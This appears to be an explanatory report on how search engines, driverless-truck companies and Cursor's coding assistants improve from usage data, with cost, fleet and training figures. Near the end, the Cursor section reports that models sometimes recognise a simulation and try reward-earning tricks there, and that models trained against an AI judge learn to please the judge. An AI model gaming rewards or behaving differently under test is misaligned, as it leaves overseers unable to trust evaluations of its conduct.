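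The other half of the study measured how data improve search results. Microsoft gave Allcott and colleagues Bing's logs for 43,991 search terms that had no record in the previous year, and they followed each term for another year. They judged relevance by the click-through rate, here the share of searches in which the user clicked the top result. They counted only the changes in clicks that they could trace to a change in the top result, because early and late searchers may want different things. For example, the first people to search for a news event may want to read about it, while later ones may only want to check its date, which they can do without clicking. This method works if extra data affect clicks only through which results Bing shows and in what order.

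They estimated that the click-through rate for a term after n searches is

r(n) = α + β × (n^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ),

where α is the rate at the start, β is about 0.0056 and θ is about 0.95. If θ were exactly 1, this would be the logarithmic curve α + β ln n, and the estimate comes close to that. Going from one search to two adds about 0.4 percentage points. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 adds about 0.6 points, but takes a thousand more searches. Each doubling is worth roughly half a point, and each needs twice as much new data as the last.

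The model predicts that Bing's average click-through rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8% if it had Google's data. When Allcott and colleagues simulated the desktop market with this gain and users' weak response to reversed results, Google's share stayed at 88.9%. Bing's share rose from 11% to 24% when the simulated users knew its true quality, paid attention and could switch without effort.

Allcott and colleagues call their analysis of Bing's logs more speculative than their other findings. New search terms may behave differently from established ones, and few become popular enough to show what happens at very high volumes. The main estimate also treats every query separately, though a version that allowed learning across queries gave similar results. The experiment left out phones, where Google's lead is largest, and its participants were better educated and earned more than American adults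 overall. Three of the five economists had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had consulted for Google in litigation.

### Why rare queries matter more

The US District Court for the District of Columbia accepted that each extra piece of data helps less than the last, but found that the point at which this begins to matter is "far from established". It noted that Google still pays to store its huge logs, presumably because they are worth the cost. It also accepted expert testimony that a small search engine's improvement speeds up as its first data come in and slows only later.

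The measured gains differ less than the dispute suggests. A study by He and colleagues found that the click-through rate rose by about 2 points as a new query went from 300 to 1,900 searches, while Allcott and colleagues' curve gives a rise of 1.5 points. An earlier study of Yahoo by Schaefer and Sapi found a gain of 3 to 5 points between 1 and 5,000 searches, compared with 6.1 on Allcott and colleagues' curve. It is harder to determine how much a gain of one or two points is worth.

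He et al. argue that a small gain in click-through rate may be worth a lot. Suppose established engines have click-through rates of about 70% on rare queries and a newcomer can reach 60% without any history. The engines then compete only over those 10 points, so a gain of 2 or 3 points closes 20 to 30% of the gap. The reversed results in Allcott et al.'s experiment suggest otherwise, since even a large drop in quality drove few people off Bing. When Allcott et al. reran their simulation with the strongest user response to quality that their data allow, sharing data still mattered much less than removing users' inertia and mistaken beliefs. But people who have just accepted money to try Bing may not react as they would after years of slightly worse results.

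An average can also hide large gains on rare queries. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, persuaded Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich, to vary the amount of data it used while keeping its algorithm the same. In April 2020 Cliqz answered the same 5,000 queries at twelve levels of data, from all of its click records down to a thousandth of them. For the half-data version, it halved the number of clicks on each link and rounded down, so a link with a single click was left with none. Human assessors then rated the results for 493 of the queries without knowing which engine had produced them.

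For popular queries, Cliqz's results stopped improving once it used about 20% of its data, and they were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, Cliqz's results were much worse and were still improving when it used all its data. Google's results were only slightly worse for rare queries than for popular ones. Rare queries made up 74% of the traffic in the sample, so Cliqz's results were weak for most searches.

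This result does not fit a purely logarithmic curve, on which ten times as much data would improve results for common and rare queries by the same amount. If the pattern at Cliqz holds for Bing, the predicted gain of 1.3 points would be an average of almost nothing for common searches and considerably more for rare ones. However, the two studies measure different things, and what counts as rare depends on the size of the log. A query that Cliqz receives once a week may be common at Google. On Bing, terms with fewer than 100 searches a year made up 38.7% of searches. The experiment also could not show whether more data would have allowed Cliqz to match Google on rare queries. Soon afterwards, the company announced that it was closing.

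A smaller company can also partly catch up by collecting its own data. Lei, Chen and Sen (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, studied a Chinese technology company whose search product mixed its own autocomplete suggestions with those of the market leader. In an experiment with 2.3 million users over 108 days, the company stopped showing some users the leader's suggestions. Those users' clicks on suggestions fell by 8 to 9% in the first three weeks but by only about 4% in the last few weeks. The loss shrank as the company gathered more searches of its own, which suggests that relying on the leader had been slowing its learning. A three-week trial would have made the leader's data look about twice as valuable as they were in the longer run.

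### From links to answers and agents

In 2024 Google introduced AI Overviews, which are generated summaries on the results page. It later added AI Mode, where people ask longer questions than in ordinary search. Chatbots such as ChatGPT answer many of the same questions. Mehta reported that Google had considered using search logs in the initial training of Gemini, its family of language models, but had decided that the benefit did not justify doing so. The Gemini chatbot was not clearly more factually accurate than its rivals, although Google had far more clicks than any of them.

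Click data therefore contributed little to the step from listing pages to writing answers. Advertising income probably helped, since it let Google fund the research that led to the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which Google published in 2017. But its competitors took the same step with investors' money, so a company didn't need a popular search engine for either the data or the money.

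Clicks still help choose the web pages that chatbots use to answer questions. A language model has no information about events after its training ends, so many chatbots retrieve current pages and base their answers on them, which is called grounding. Google grounds Gemini with FastSearch, which derives mainly from RankEmbed, a ranking model trained on part of 70 days of search logs and on human raters' scores for search results. Mehta ordered Google to share some of the click data behind Glue and RankEmbed with competitors, because Google had gained its advantage in such data partly through illegal contracts.

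Rare questions remain difficult here too. Witnesses told Mehta that a company with enough money can fairly soon build an index that answers 80% of queries, but that the last 20% need very specific and often obscure pages. Tech Policy Press doubts that grounding requires an index as large as Google's, because FastSearch seems to need only a smaller set of good websites. That may be enough for common questions, but FastSearch's results are less reliable than ordinary search results.

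As answers replace links, clicks become less informative. Someone who reads a summary and leaves may be satisfied or may have given up, and the log is the same either way. Human raters can judge some of these answers, but a company has to pay for each judgment. Conversations provide other clues, such as a follow-up question, a rephrased request or a complaint. The company that runs the chatbot gets these clues, and that company is often not Google. In March 2025 Google estimated that ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day and its own Gemini app about 140 million.

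A search agent, which acts on what it finds, could provide a better signal than any of these. If it books a hotel, the company can see whether the booking went through and whether the customer cancelled it the next day. But an agent may open twenty pages before it books anything, and a ranking system that treated those visits as ordinary clicks would learn partly from a model's judgment instead of a person's.

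## What trucking companies earn and learn from each kind of paid haulage

A bad search result does little harm, but a loaded truck in the US can weigh 36 tonnes, so its maker can't release a poor driverless version and rely on the public to correct it. Companies therefore start with paid work that is easier or more closely supervised. Some sell driver assistance for trucks that still have drivers. Others run driverless trucks on private roads, or haul freight on a few highway routes they know well.

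### Selling help to a driver who stays

PlusAI, a Californian company, released PlusDrive, a level 2 system for highway driving, in 2021. Amazon ordered 1,000 units that year and obtained the right to buy up to a fifth of the company. In China, Inceptio develops a similar system, which the truck makers Dongfeng and Sinotruk build into new vehicles. Inceptio's customers are freight companies such as the parcel carrier ZTO Express.

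These customers still pay their drivers, which limits what they will pay for the system. The American Transportation Research Institute put the average cost of running a US truck in 2024 at $2.26 a mile, including about 48 cents for fuel and about a dollar for the driver's pay and benefits. On a truck that covers 100,000 miles a year, a system that cut fuel use by 5% would save about $2,400, while one that replaced the driver would save about $100,000. Assistance can also prevent crashes and make drivers less tired, but the difference in savings is large enough to explain why PlusAI has moved on to SuperDrive, a system meant to work with no driver.

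Driver assistance builds up mileage quickly because many freight companies can use it at once without changing how they work. By 2024, Inceptio's trucks had covered more than 100 million kilometres (62 million miles) on commercial trips. They drove at full speed, with real loads, on the kind of road where a driverless truck would have to work.

Haulage with a driver on board gives the company plenty of miles, but the feedback is not as good. A driver may take the wheel because the system was about to make a mistake, or just to stop for lunch. If the driver brakes early, the company doesn't find out whether the system would have braked in time. Drivers can also switch the system off in roadworks or heavy rain, so the company learns least about the conditions that are hardest for a driverless truck.

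### Sand, ore and containers

Kodiak AI first removed the driver in a place with little traffic. Its main customer for driverless trucks is Atlas Energy Solutions, which supplies sand to oil wells in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico and has made an initial commitment of 100 trucks, according to Kodiak AI (2025). Atlas owns the trucks and Kodiak supplies the driving system. Kodiak AI (2026) announced with its second-quarter results that by the end of June 2026 the fleet had grown to 35 vehicles and Kodiak's trucks had done more than 40,000 hours of paid driverless work.

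Three months earlier, the totals were 28 trucks and 23,500 hours, according to Kodiak AI's first-quarter results (2026). The fleet therefore worked about 16,500 hours in the second quarter, or nearly six hours per truck per day. Aurora counts miles instead of hours. If Kodiak's trucks averaged 15 miles an hour, which is only a guess, 40,000 hours would be 600,000 miles.

Kodiak had operating expenses of $47.2 million and an operating loss of $43.7 million in that quarter, according to Quartr's *Kodiak AI (KDK) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). This implies revenue of about $3.5 million, or at most about $110,000 for each driverless truck. The true figure per truck is probably lower, because Kodiak also hauls highway freight with a safety driver on board. At $110,000 a truck, Kodiak would need about 425 trucks to cover the quarter's expenses, more than four times Atlas's commitment, even without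 counting the cost of running the extra trucks. Kodiak raised $100 million in May by selling shares and expects its cash to last into the second quarter of 2027, after which it will need more capital.

Some of this experience carries over to highways. The trucks in the Permian Basin use the same core driving system that Kodiak plans to use for long-haul freight, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). Kodiak learns there how to keep sensors and computers working through dust and vibration, and how to support trucks with nobody in the cab to check a tyre. It learns much less about merging into fast traffic. Highway driving also requires sensors with a much longer range. The lidar on Aurora's trucks, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, can detect objects more than 400 metres away, which gives the truck about 14 seconds to respond at 65 miles an hour.

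Kodiak's schedule suggests that experience from the oilfield transfers only partly to the Dallas–Houston route. After more than a year of paid driverless work in the oilfield, Kodiak still had an observer in its trucks on that route in September 2026, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). The trucks were completing the run without the observer taking control, and Kodiak planned to remove the observer by the end of the year.

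Mines and ports have used driverless vehicles for much longer. Komatsu began running driverless haul trucks in a Chilean copper mine in 2008, and a container terminal in Rotterdam has used driverless vehicles since the 1990s. Both were commercial successes, but neither led to a driverless highway truck. The operator of a mine or terminal can keep outsiders away and control where every vehicle goes, so the vehicles avoid most of what makes public roads difficult.

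### Hauling freight on the highway itself

Aurora Innovation, based in Pittsburgh, launched commercial driverless trucks in Texas in May 2025. It had previously hauled freight for paying customers in autonomous trucks with people on board. One such pilot in Texas, for the food distributor McLane, began in 2023 and has logged more than 280,000 autonomous miles, according to Trucking Dive. By June 2026, Aurora's trucks had driven 440,000 miles without a driver, according to *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026).

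A couple of weeks after the launch, Paccar, which made the trucks, asked Aurora to put observers back in the cabs. The observers did not drive, but most of the 440,000 "driverless" miles had one on board. In July 2026 Aurora began running a second fleet, using another maker's trucks, with nobody in the driver's seat. It had 25 trucks in operation at the time and expected to have about 200 by the end of the year, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026).

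Aurora plans to sell its service in two forms, and the Chinese financial news site 中财网 (2026) reported the target prices in *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光*. Aurora wants more than $2 a mile for full haulage, in which it controls the truck and carries the insurance, and more than 85 cents a mile for the driving system alone, on trucks that the customer buys and manages. A human driver costs more than the driving system, at about a dollar a mile. Aurora plans to start moving customers to the cheaper service in 2027. Hirschbach Motor Lines, a refrigerated-freight carrier, plans to put 500 Aurora-equipped trucks in its fleet in 2027 and 2028.

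| | Assistance (PlusAI, Inceptio) | Private roads (Kodiak) | Highway routes (Aurora) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Freight companies that still employ the driver | A sand supplier that owns the trucks | Carriers and distributors |
| Price | Limited by savings on fuel and crashes | At most about $110,000 per truck in the second quarter of 2026 | Targets of over $2 a mile for haulage, over $0.85 for the system |
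| Driverless fleet in mid-2026 | None | 35 trucks | 25 trucks |
| Experience | Over 62 million miles with a driver (Inceptio) | Over 40,000 driverless hours | About 440,000 driverless miles |
| Main feedback | Drivers' corrections | Stops, faults, calls for remote help | Stops, faults, calls for remote help, observers' reports |
| Likeness to open-highway driving | Same roads, but a person handles the hard parts | Low | The same work, on chosen routes |

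### Who has paid for Aurora's experience

In the second quarter of 2026, Aurora earned $2 million from customers and used another $225 million of cash in its operations. Customers therefore covered less than 1% of the total outlay.

Only a small share of even that income came from driverless miles. Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reported a total of just over 250,000 driverless miles in January, so the trucks added about 190,000 between then and June. At $2 a mile, those would have brought in $380,000, roughly an eighth of the $3 million Aurora earned in the first half of the year. The rest presumably came from trips with a safety driver.

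Investors have covered the difference. Aurora raised $483 million in August 2024, according to Quartr's *Aurora Innovation (AUR) Q3 2024 earnings summary*. That would cover just over two quarters at the latest rate of spending. The company lost $816 million in 2025, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix* (2026), and another $492 million in the first half of 2026. Dividing these losses by 440,000 driverless miles gives almost $3,000 per mile. This is a crude measure because the money also went to new hardware, supervised driving and engineering for later years, but it is far above any plausible freight rate.

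How many trucks would Aurora need to pay its own way? If F is its yearly spending apart from the cost of running trucks, m is the number of miles each truck covers in a year, p is the price per mile and c is the cost of running a truck for a mile, then the fleet has to contain

N = F / (m × (p − c))

trucks. Four quarters like the latest one would make F about $900 million. Aurora expects 200 trucks to earn at a rate of about $80 million a year, or $400,000 each, which at $2 a mile means 200,000 miles per truck. That is about twice what a truck with a single driver usually covers. Analysts were more cautious in February, when they expected revenue of about $348,500 per truck for 2025, according to Jain and Rajput (2026), in *Aurora Innovation poised for sharp revenue takeoff through 2030*.

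Running costs are harder to estimate. Without the driver, the 2024 industry average is about $1.26 a mile. If the sensors, computers and remote staff add 24 cents, the running cost is $1.50 a mile for full haulage and roughly 25 cents when the customer runs the truck.

| What Aurora sells | Price per mile | Running cost per mile | Trucks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full haulage, if running the trucks cost nothing | $2.00 | $0 | 2,250 |
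| Full haulage | $2.00 | $1.50 | 9,000 |
| Driving system, if supporting it cost nothing | $0.85 | $0 | 5,300 |
| Driving system | $0.85 | $0.25 | 7,500 |

Only the prices in the table are Aurora's, and its other spending could fall once the system is mature. If F dropped to $300 million, 2,500 trucks running the driving system alone would be enough. Still, the fleet in every row is more than ten times the size of the one Aurora hopes to have at the end of 2026. A larger fleet also helps cover Aurora's spending only if each mile earns more than it costs. MarketBeat (2026) reported that Aurora was aiming for a break-even gross margin by the end of 2026, which means p would only equal c. The 200 trucks would then cover their own costs but contribute nothing towards the $900 million.

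Production is speeding up. Aurora (2026) expected Roush, which fits out its trucks, to reach a rate of 1,000 a year in October. Volvo plans to have more than 300 autonomous trucks by the end of 2027, according to FreightWaves' *Volvo Autonomous Solutions to remove safety drivers in Q1 2027*. The new hardware costs half as much as the old and should last for a million miles. Over that distance, the driving system alone would bring in $850,000. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported that Aurora expects its 2027 revenue to be 150% higher than its late-2026 level. If that level is the $80 million rate, 2027 revenue would be $200 million, before the cost of running any trucks.

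Aurora expects positive free cash flow in 2028. It had nearly $1.2 billion at the end of June 2026, which would last a little over five quarters at its latest rate of spending, until around autumn 2027. Unless it spends less or grows faster than planned, investors will have to pay for part of the next step too.

### How a logged event becomes an improvement

Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, told the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives that the company uses sensor data from its vehicles to build maps, train its self-driving system and keep improving it. Developers across the industry follow much the same steps, for example when a truck encounters a strip of torn tyre in the lane.

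The truck's software first has to detect which events are worth saving. If the cameras, lidar and radar produce a gigabyte of data every second, a ten-hour trip produces 36 terabytes, most of which shows an empty road. The software therefore saves a short clip only when triggered by an event such as hard braking, a call for remote help, a person taking the wheel, or conflicting readings from two sensors. In this case the camera detects a dark patch, the lidar detects almost nothing, and the truck brakes late. With poorly chosen triggers, the software would miss the event, and the company would add the mile to its total without learning anything from it.

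Next, either people or a large model at the company's data centre must label what was in the clip, for example by drawing a box around the tyre in each frame. The large model has an advantage over the one in the truck because it can look at the whole clip. If a shape is unclear at 200 metres but obviously rubber at 20, the large model can apply the label from the later frames to the earlier ones.

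Engineers then rebuild the scene in simulation and check whether the current software repeats its mistake. They vary the truck's speed, the light, the position of the tyre and the cars in the next lane to find out which other conditions cause the mistake. They also search old recordings for similar debris that did not set off a trigger. They then retrain the model on all of these examples so that it recognises the tyre sooner.

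A model that gets better at spotting torn tyres may also start braking for plastic bags and shadows, which is dangerous when another truck is following closely. Engineers therefore run regression tests, which check the new version against a library of earlier situations, including ones the old version handled well, to make sure it has not become worse. If the new version passes, the company tries it on a closed track and on supervised trucks before releasing it to the driverless fleet.

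When a truck makes a mistake, the remedy is often a simple repair rather than retraining. A mechanic can clean a dirty lens, and a programmer can update an old map or correct a badly written rule. A company can therefore learn a lot from operating trucks, and make them more reliable, without having much of a data flywheel.

Commercial use also shows developers which problems cost the most. Aurora's *AUR Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026) reports that bad weather constrained the company's Texas operations about 40% of the time in 2025. The company then validated driverless operation in rain, fog and heavy wind. If the trucks had been parked for all of that 40%, removing the weather limit would have allowed up to two thirds more driving with the same fleet.

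Driverless trucks mostly improve the system on routes where it already works. A driverless truck that stays parked in the rain, for example, records nothing about driving in the rain. The experience needed for a wider operating domain usually comes from trucks with a person on board. Aurora began supervised tests at weigh stations and fuel stops in early 2026, according to its *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026). It expects skills from surface streets to help, such as those the trucks use on the seven miles between the highway and a site in Houston.

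Fleet size matters most for rare events. If a dangerous situation arises once in a million miles, there is about a 36% chance that Aurora's driverless trucks have encountered it at least once in their 440,000 miles. Inceptio's drivers would have encountered it about 60 times in their 62 million miles. A fleet of 200 trucks that each cover 200,000 miles a year would encounter it 40 times a year, and would match Aurora's total driverless mileage every four days. Aurora has therefore had too few driverless trucks so far for their records to be its main source of improvement.

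### What simulation can replace

If developers could simulate rare events, they would need fewer miles of driving and fewer customers. Raquel Urtasun, who had led research at Uber's self-driving unit, founded Waabi in Toronto in 2021 on roughly this idea. Waabi trains and tests its system mainly in a simulator and uses a small number of real trucks to check the results.

In older simulators, artists built roads and cars by hand, as in a video game, and a model trained on them could fail on real camera images. In *UniSim* (2023), Urtasun and colleagues built software that turned one recorded drive into an editable three-dimensional scene. They could remove a car, add one that cut in, or move the truck into the next lane, and the software generated what the cameras and lidar would have picked up. The simulation is also closed-loop, meaning the scene responds when the truck brakes, whereas a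 recording shows only what happened after the original decision.

In Farboodi and Veldkamp's terms, a simulator of this kind raises z, the amount of data a company gets from each unit it sells. It can turn one near miss into thousands of variations, some too dangerous to stage with real vehicles. The variations are worth less than thousands of separate near misses because they all start from the same road, weather and kind of mistake.

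Waabi reported in 2025 that its simulator was 99.7% realistic, a score based on how closely a simulated truck's path matches that of a real truck in the same situation. This is useful evidence about ordinary driving. However, a company can only make this comparison for situations its trucks have driven, and a simulator with a high average score can still make large errors in unusual ones. Engineers have to learn from the real world how often a ladder falls off a pickup truck, or how a sensor behaves after six months of road salt, before they can simulate it.

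Simulation can therefore replace many of the miles a company would drive to practise known situations and run regression tests, but few of the miles that reveal new problems. Companies that use it also still need funding. Waabi raised $200 million from investors in 2024, and it missed its target of launching driverless trucks in 2025. If it does match Aurora's performance with far fewer miles, that will be strong evidence that rivals can do without the data a company gets from paid haulage.

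### Would modest revenue have saved the companies that failed?

Paxton describes the self-driving truck industry of the early 2020s as a graveyard of failed start-ups and research projects. Several of the failures had enough money, an early product to sell, or both, which we wouldn't expect if early revenue were what gets a company to autonomy.

In 2023 Waymo put its trucks aside to concentrate on robot taxis, which it thought were the better opportunity. It could have afforded to continue with trucks, because its parent, Alphabet, earned far more from search advertising than any truck programme could have cost. A few million dollars of freight income would hardly have changed Waymo's decision.

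TuSimple raised more than $1 billion when it listed its shares in 2021, and at the end of that year one of its trucks drove about 80 miles in Arizona with nobody on board. In 2022 it earned about $9 million from freight and lost more than $470 million. That year one of its trucks hit a highway barrier with a safety driver in the cab, and the board dismissed the chief executive during an investigation into the company's links with a Chinese start-up. TuSimple still had hundreds of millions of dollars when it announced in 2023 that it would wind down its US business.

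Embark ran out of willing investors before it had a product to sell at scale. Investors valued it at about $5 billion when it went public in 2021, and Applied Intuition, a maker of simulation software, bought it two years later for $71 million. Embark needed substantial income to keep going without new investment. Under the assumptions used for Aurora's driving system, a company that spends $100 million a year needs more than 800 driverless trucks to break even, and Embark had none in regular service.

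Starsky Robotics was much smaller, so a little revenue should have covered more of its spending, and it earned some from an ordinary trucking business that it ran alongside its research. In 2019 it sent a truck down a Florida highway with nobody inside, and a remote driver handled the parts of the trip that the software could not. It closed in early 2020. Its co-founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, argued in *The End of Starsky Robotics* (2020) that each further improvement in the AI had become far more expensive than the last, and that investors had lost interest when the promised breakthroughs did not arrive. The freight market was also in recession. Ordinary haulage makes very little profit on its revenue. A fleet of 40 trucks that each drive 100,000 miles a year at $2 a mile takes in $8 million, and at a 5% margin it has $400,000 left, enough to pay two or three engineers.

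Locomation is the closest example of a company that an early product might have saved. It planned to run trucks in pairs, with a person driving the first while the second followed by itself and its driver rested. Carriers would have saved money long before trucks could run without either driver, and one carrier, Wilson Logistics, agreed in 2020 to equip more than 1,000 trucks. But the orders would have brought in money only once Locomation delivered working systems, and it shut down in 2023 before it could. Selling a simpler driver-assistance product earlier might have kept it going long enough, though PlusAI and Inceptio each sold one and still raised hundreds of millions of dollars from investors.

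Aurora's revenue from customers also seems too small to explain its survival. Analysts expected the company to earn $3.6 million in 2025, less than half of what TuSimple had earned in 2022. Aurora kept going because it could still raise money.

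## How everyday use of coding assistants becomes training

A coding assistant gets a reaction from its user within seconds, while a truck developer may have to log a million miles to encounter one rare event. The best-documented example is Cursor, an AI code editor made by a company of the same name. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026, according to Cursor (2026), and Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) that the product became Grok Build in November. Cursor's engineers have described two systems that learn directly from customers. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, and Composer is an agent that carries out whole requests.

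### When to show a suggestion

Tab is a small, fast model that runs every time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor. It predicts what the programmer will do next, and if its confidence is high enough, the editor shows a suggestion that the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. In 2025 it handled more than 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

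Recording a user's reaction to a suggestion is simple. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how the developers of RLinf, a framework for reinforcement learning, reproduced Cursor's method in an open-source editor plugin. They logged a suggestion as accepted if the user pressed Tab, and as rejected if the user made a different edit or let ten seconds pass. A single record means little, because a suggestion can be logged as rejected when a phone call interrupts the user.

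Frequent wrong suggestions distract people, and sometimes even a perfect model could not predict what the programmer wants to do next. The assistant therefore has to learn when to show nothing. GitHub Copilot, an earlier assistant, used a separate small model for this in 2022. That model computed a score from 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the last suggestion, and blocked any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead used reinforcement learning to train Tab itself to withhold suggestions.

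In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues describe, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when its chance of acceptance, p, is above 25%, because one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones. If the model shows 100 suggestions that each have a 40% chance of acceptance, its total reward is, on average, 40 × 0.75 − 60 × 0.25 = 15. If each has only a 10% chance, the total is −15, which is worse than showing nothing. Engineers who wanted the assistant to make fewer suggestions could set the rewards at 0.5 and −0.5, which would raise the threshold to 50%. Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and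 the chance to make more suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300 of them. If the 28% is a relative increase, the new model would make 790 suggestions in the same situations, and users would accept about 303, roughly as many as before. Rejections would fall by about 30%, from 700 to about 487.

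### Why the data must come from the current model

Tab learns by a policy gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model behaves partly at random. If s is the state of the code, a is what the model does, π(a|s) is the probability that the model does it, and R is the reward, then the average reward J rises fastest in the direction

∇J = E[R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a|s)].

∇ stands for the direction in which to adjust the model's internal numbers, and E for an average over many situations. That average must weight each action by how often the current model takes it. Once engineers update the model, the old records describe the previous version.

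Suppose an old version proposed completion A 90% of the time and completion B 10% of the time, and an update makes the two equally likely. A thousand old records contain about 100 cases of B, whereas the new model would produce about 500. Engineers can count each B record five times to correct this, but then a few odd reactions to B also count five times. No correction helps with a completion that the old version never proposed.

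Cursor therefore releases new checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, throughout the day. In 2025, releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, a two-hour cycle covers about 33 million. Cursor's data go out of date because the company changes its own model, whereas Farboodi and Veldkamp's firms lose knowledge because the world changes. A large user base can supply a fresh batch of data before the next update.

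### From single edits to whole requests

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits code until it has carried out a request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), describes how Cursor trains the agent on live use. Each training cycle takes about five hours and starts with billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' interactions with the current version. Software converts users' responses into rewards, which the training system uses to adjust all of the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Engineers then run regression tests on the new version and release it if the results are good.

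The signal is less direct than with Tab, because users have no single key to press when a result is good. Cursor measures, among other things, whether an edit stays in the code and whether the user's next message expresses dissatisfaction. The company compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions at the same time. With live training, the rate at which edits persisted rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

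These gains are modest. Jackson and colleagues do not give the starting rates or margins of error, but if the changes are relative and users had been keeping 80% of edits, they would now keep about 82%. If 10% of follow-up messages had expressed dissatisfaction, about 9.7% would now. Such gains could add up over many cycles, though the published figures do not show how quickly they shrink.

### Simulating a computer and simulating a person

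Cursor does most of its agent training in simulation. Programming suits this better than robotics, because a copy of a computer behaves almost exactly like the original. A test run in a copied project passes or fails just as it would on a customer's machine. To train Composer 2, Cursor ran hundreds of thousands of virtual machines at once, each with a full development environment, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Cursor could also save a machine partway through a task and make copies that continued from that point.

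The person giving the instructions is much harder to simulate. CursorBench, Cursor's private test set, uses tasks from its own engineers' work sessions, and half of the task descriptions are shorter than about 390 characters. The typical description in three public test sets is three to eight times as long. In one CursorBench task, an engineer reports an error message that appears even though the second and third attempts succeeded, points to a file and some logs, and asks for a fix. Simulating this engineer would require knowing what they had left out, which answers would satisfy them, and when they would lose patience.

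An AI model can rate an assistant's suggestions in place of users, but the assistant then learns to produce what the model rates highly. RLinf's developers had too few real users for their reproduction, so they asked a language model to score code completions from 0 to 10. Training raised a small model's average score from 4.532 to 6.897, above the 6.545 of a model from the same family with about 20 times as many parameters. The same kind of AI judge also scored the final test, so the result shows that the training method can raise the judge's scores, but a programmer might disagree with them.

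Real use also removes the risk that a model behaves differently because it recognises a simulation. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models sometimes recognise a simulation and then try tricks that earn a higher reward there.

### How much of Composer came from live use

Live training cannot build an agent from scratch, because people will not use a bad agent and so will not give it feedback. In the same interview, Cassano called live training "pretty inefficient". It needs very large batches, and many of the chips sit idle while users produce the next batch.

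A real user also gives the agent only one attempt at each request. In simulation, engineers can let it try the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the results. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, and 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25. Training then reinforces each success by 0.75 and discourages each failure by 0.25. With a single failed attempt, engineers cannot tell whether the agent did badly or the task was too hard. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, the company that ran the model during this training, called live learning the "cherry on top".

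Cursor did not build Composer 2's foundation either. It started from Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion weights that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had published for others to download and modify. Cursor first trained it further on a large collection of text, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on simulated tasks. *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives the scores before and after, in percent:

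| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, in Cursor's tests | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Kimi K2.5, according to Moonshot | – | 73.0 | 50.8 |
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

SWE-bench Multilingual consists of repairs to public software projects, and Terminal-Bench consists of tasks that an agent does by typing commands. Kimi K2.5, before any training by Cursor, did almost as well as Composer 1 on CursorBench and better on these two public tests. Cursor's further training, which produced Composer 2, added 25 points on CursorBench. Some of that gain probably came from practice with Cursor's own tools, because Composer 2 scored less than a point above Moonshot's figure for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual.

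The Cursor team credits these gains to the further training on text and to the simulated tasks. The published A/B results for live feedback measure users' behaviour, so they don't give its exact share of the benchmark gains. But the other two stages turned a general model into a strong coding agent, and live feedback then made small changes to it.

Cursor trained later versions in a similar way. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, the company kept the same Kimi base and used 25 times as many artificial tasks, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and Composer has to rebuild it so that the program's tests pass again. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, notes that the company has not disclosed what was in the extra text.

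Customers' work can also reach a model by slower routes, such as feedback. Users rate responses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and add comments, which Cursor sorts to find weaknesses to correct in the next model. In AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), Lee Robinson of Cursor called this the outer loop and the training on difficult, checkable tasks the inner loop. He expects the "massive speed-ups" to come from the inner loop. User feedback helps engineers decide which tasks to build, but most of the training takes place away from users.

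Cursor used records of use on a much larger scale to train Grok 4.5, which it developed with SpaceX's AI division and released in July 2026. The training data included "trillions of tokens of Cursor data", according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*. These data showed how programmers work and how agents respond to them. A model can learn from such records by predicting what comes next, even if nobody has turned the users' reactions into rewards and the records come from an older model. Cursor did not publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without these data. Its own benchmark, CursorBench, can't establish whether they improved the model, because it draws mostly on Cursor's codebase, and the company accidentally included an old copy of that codebase in the training data.

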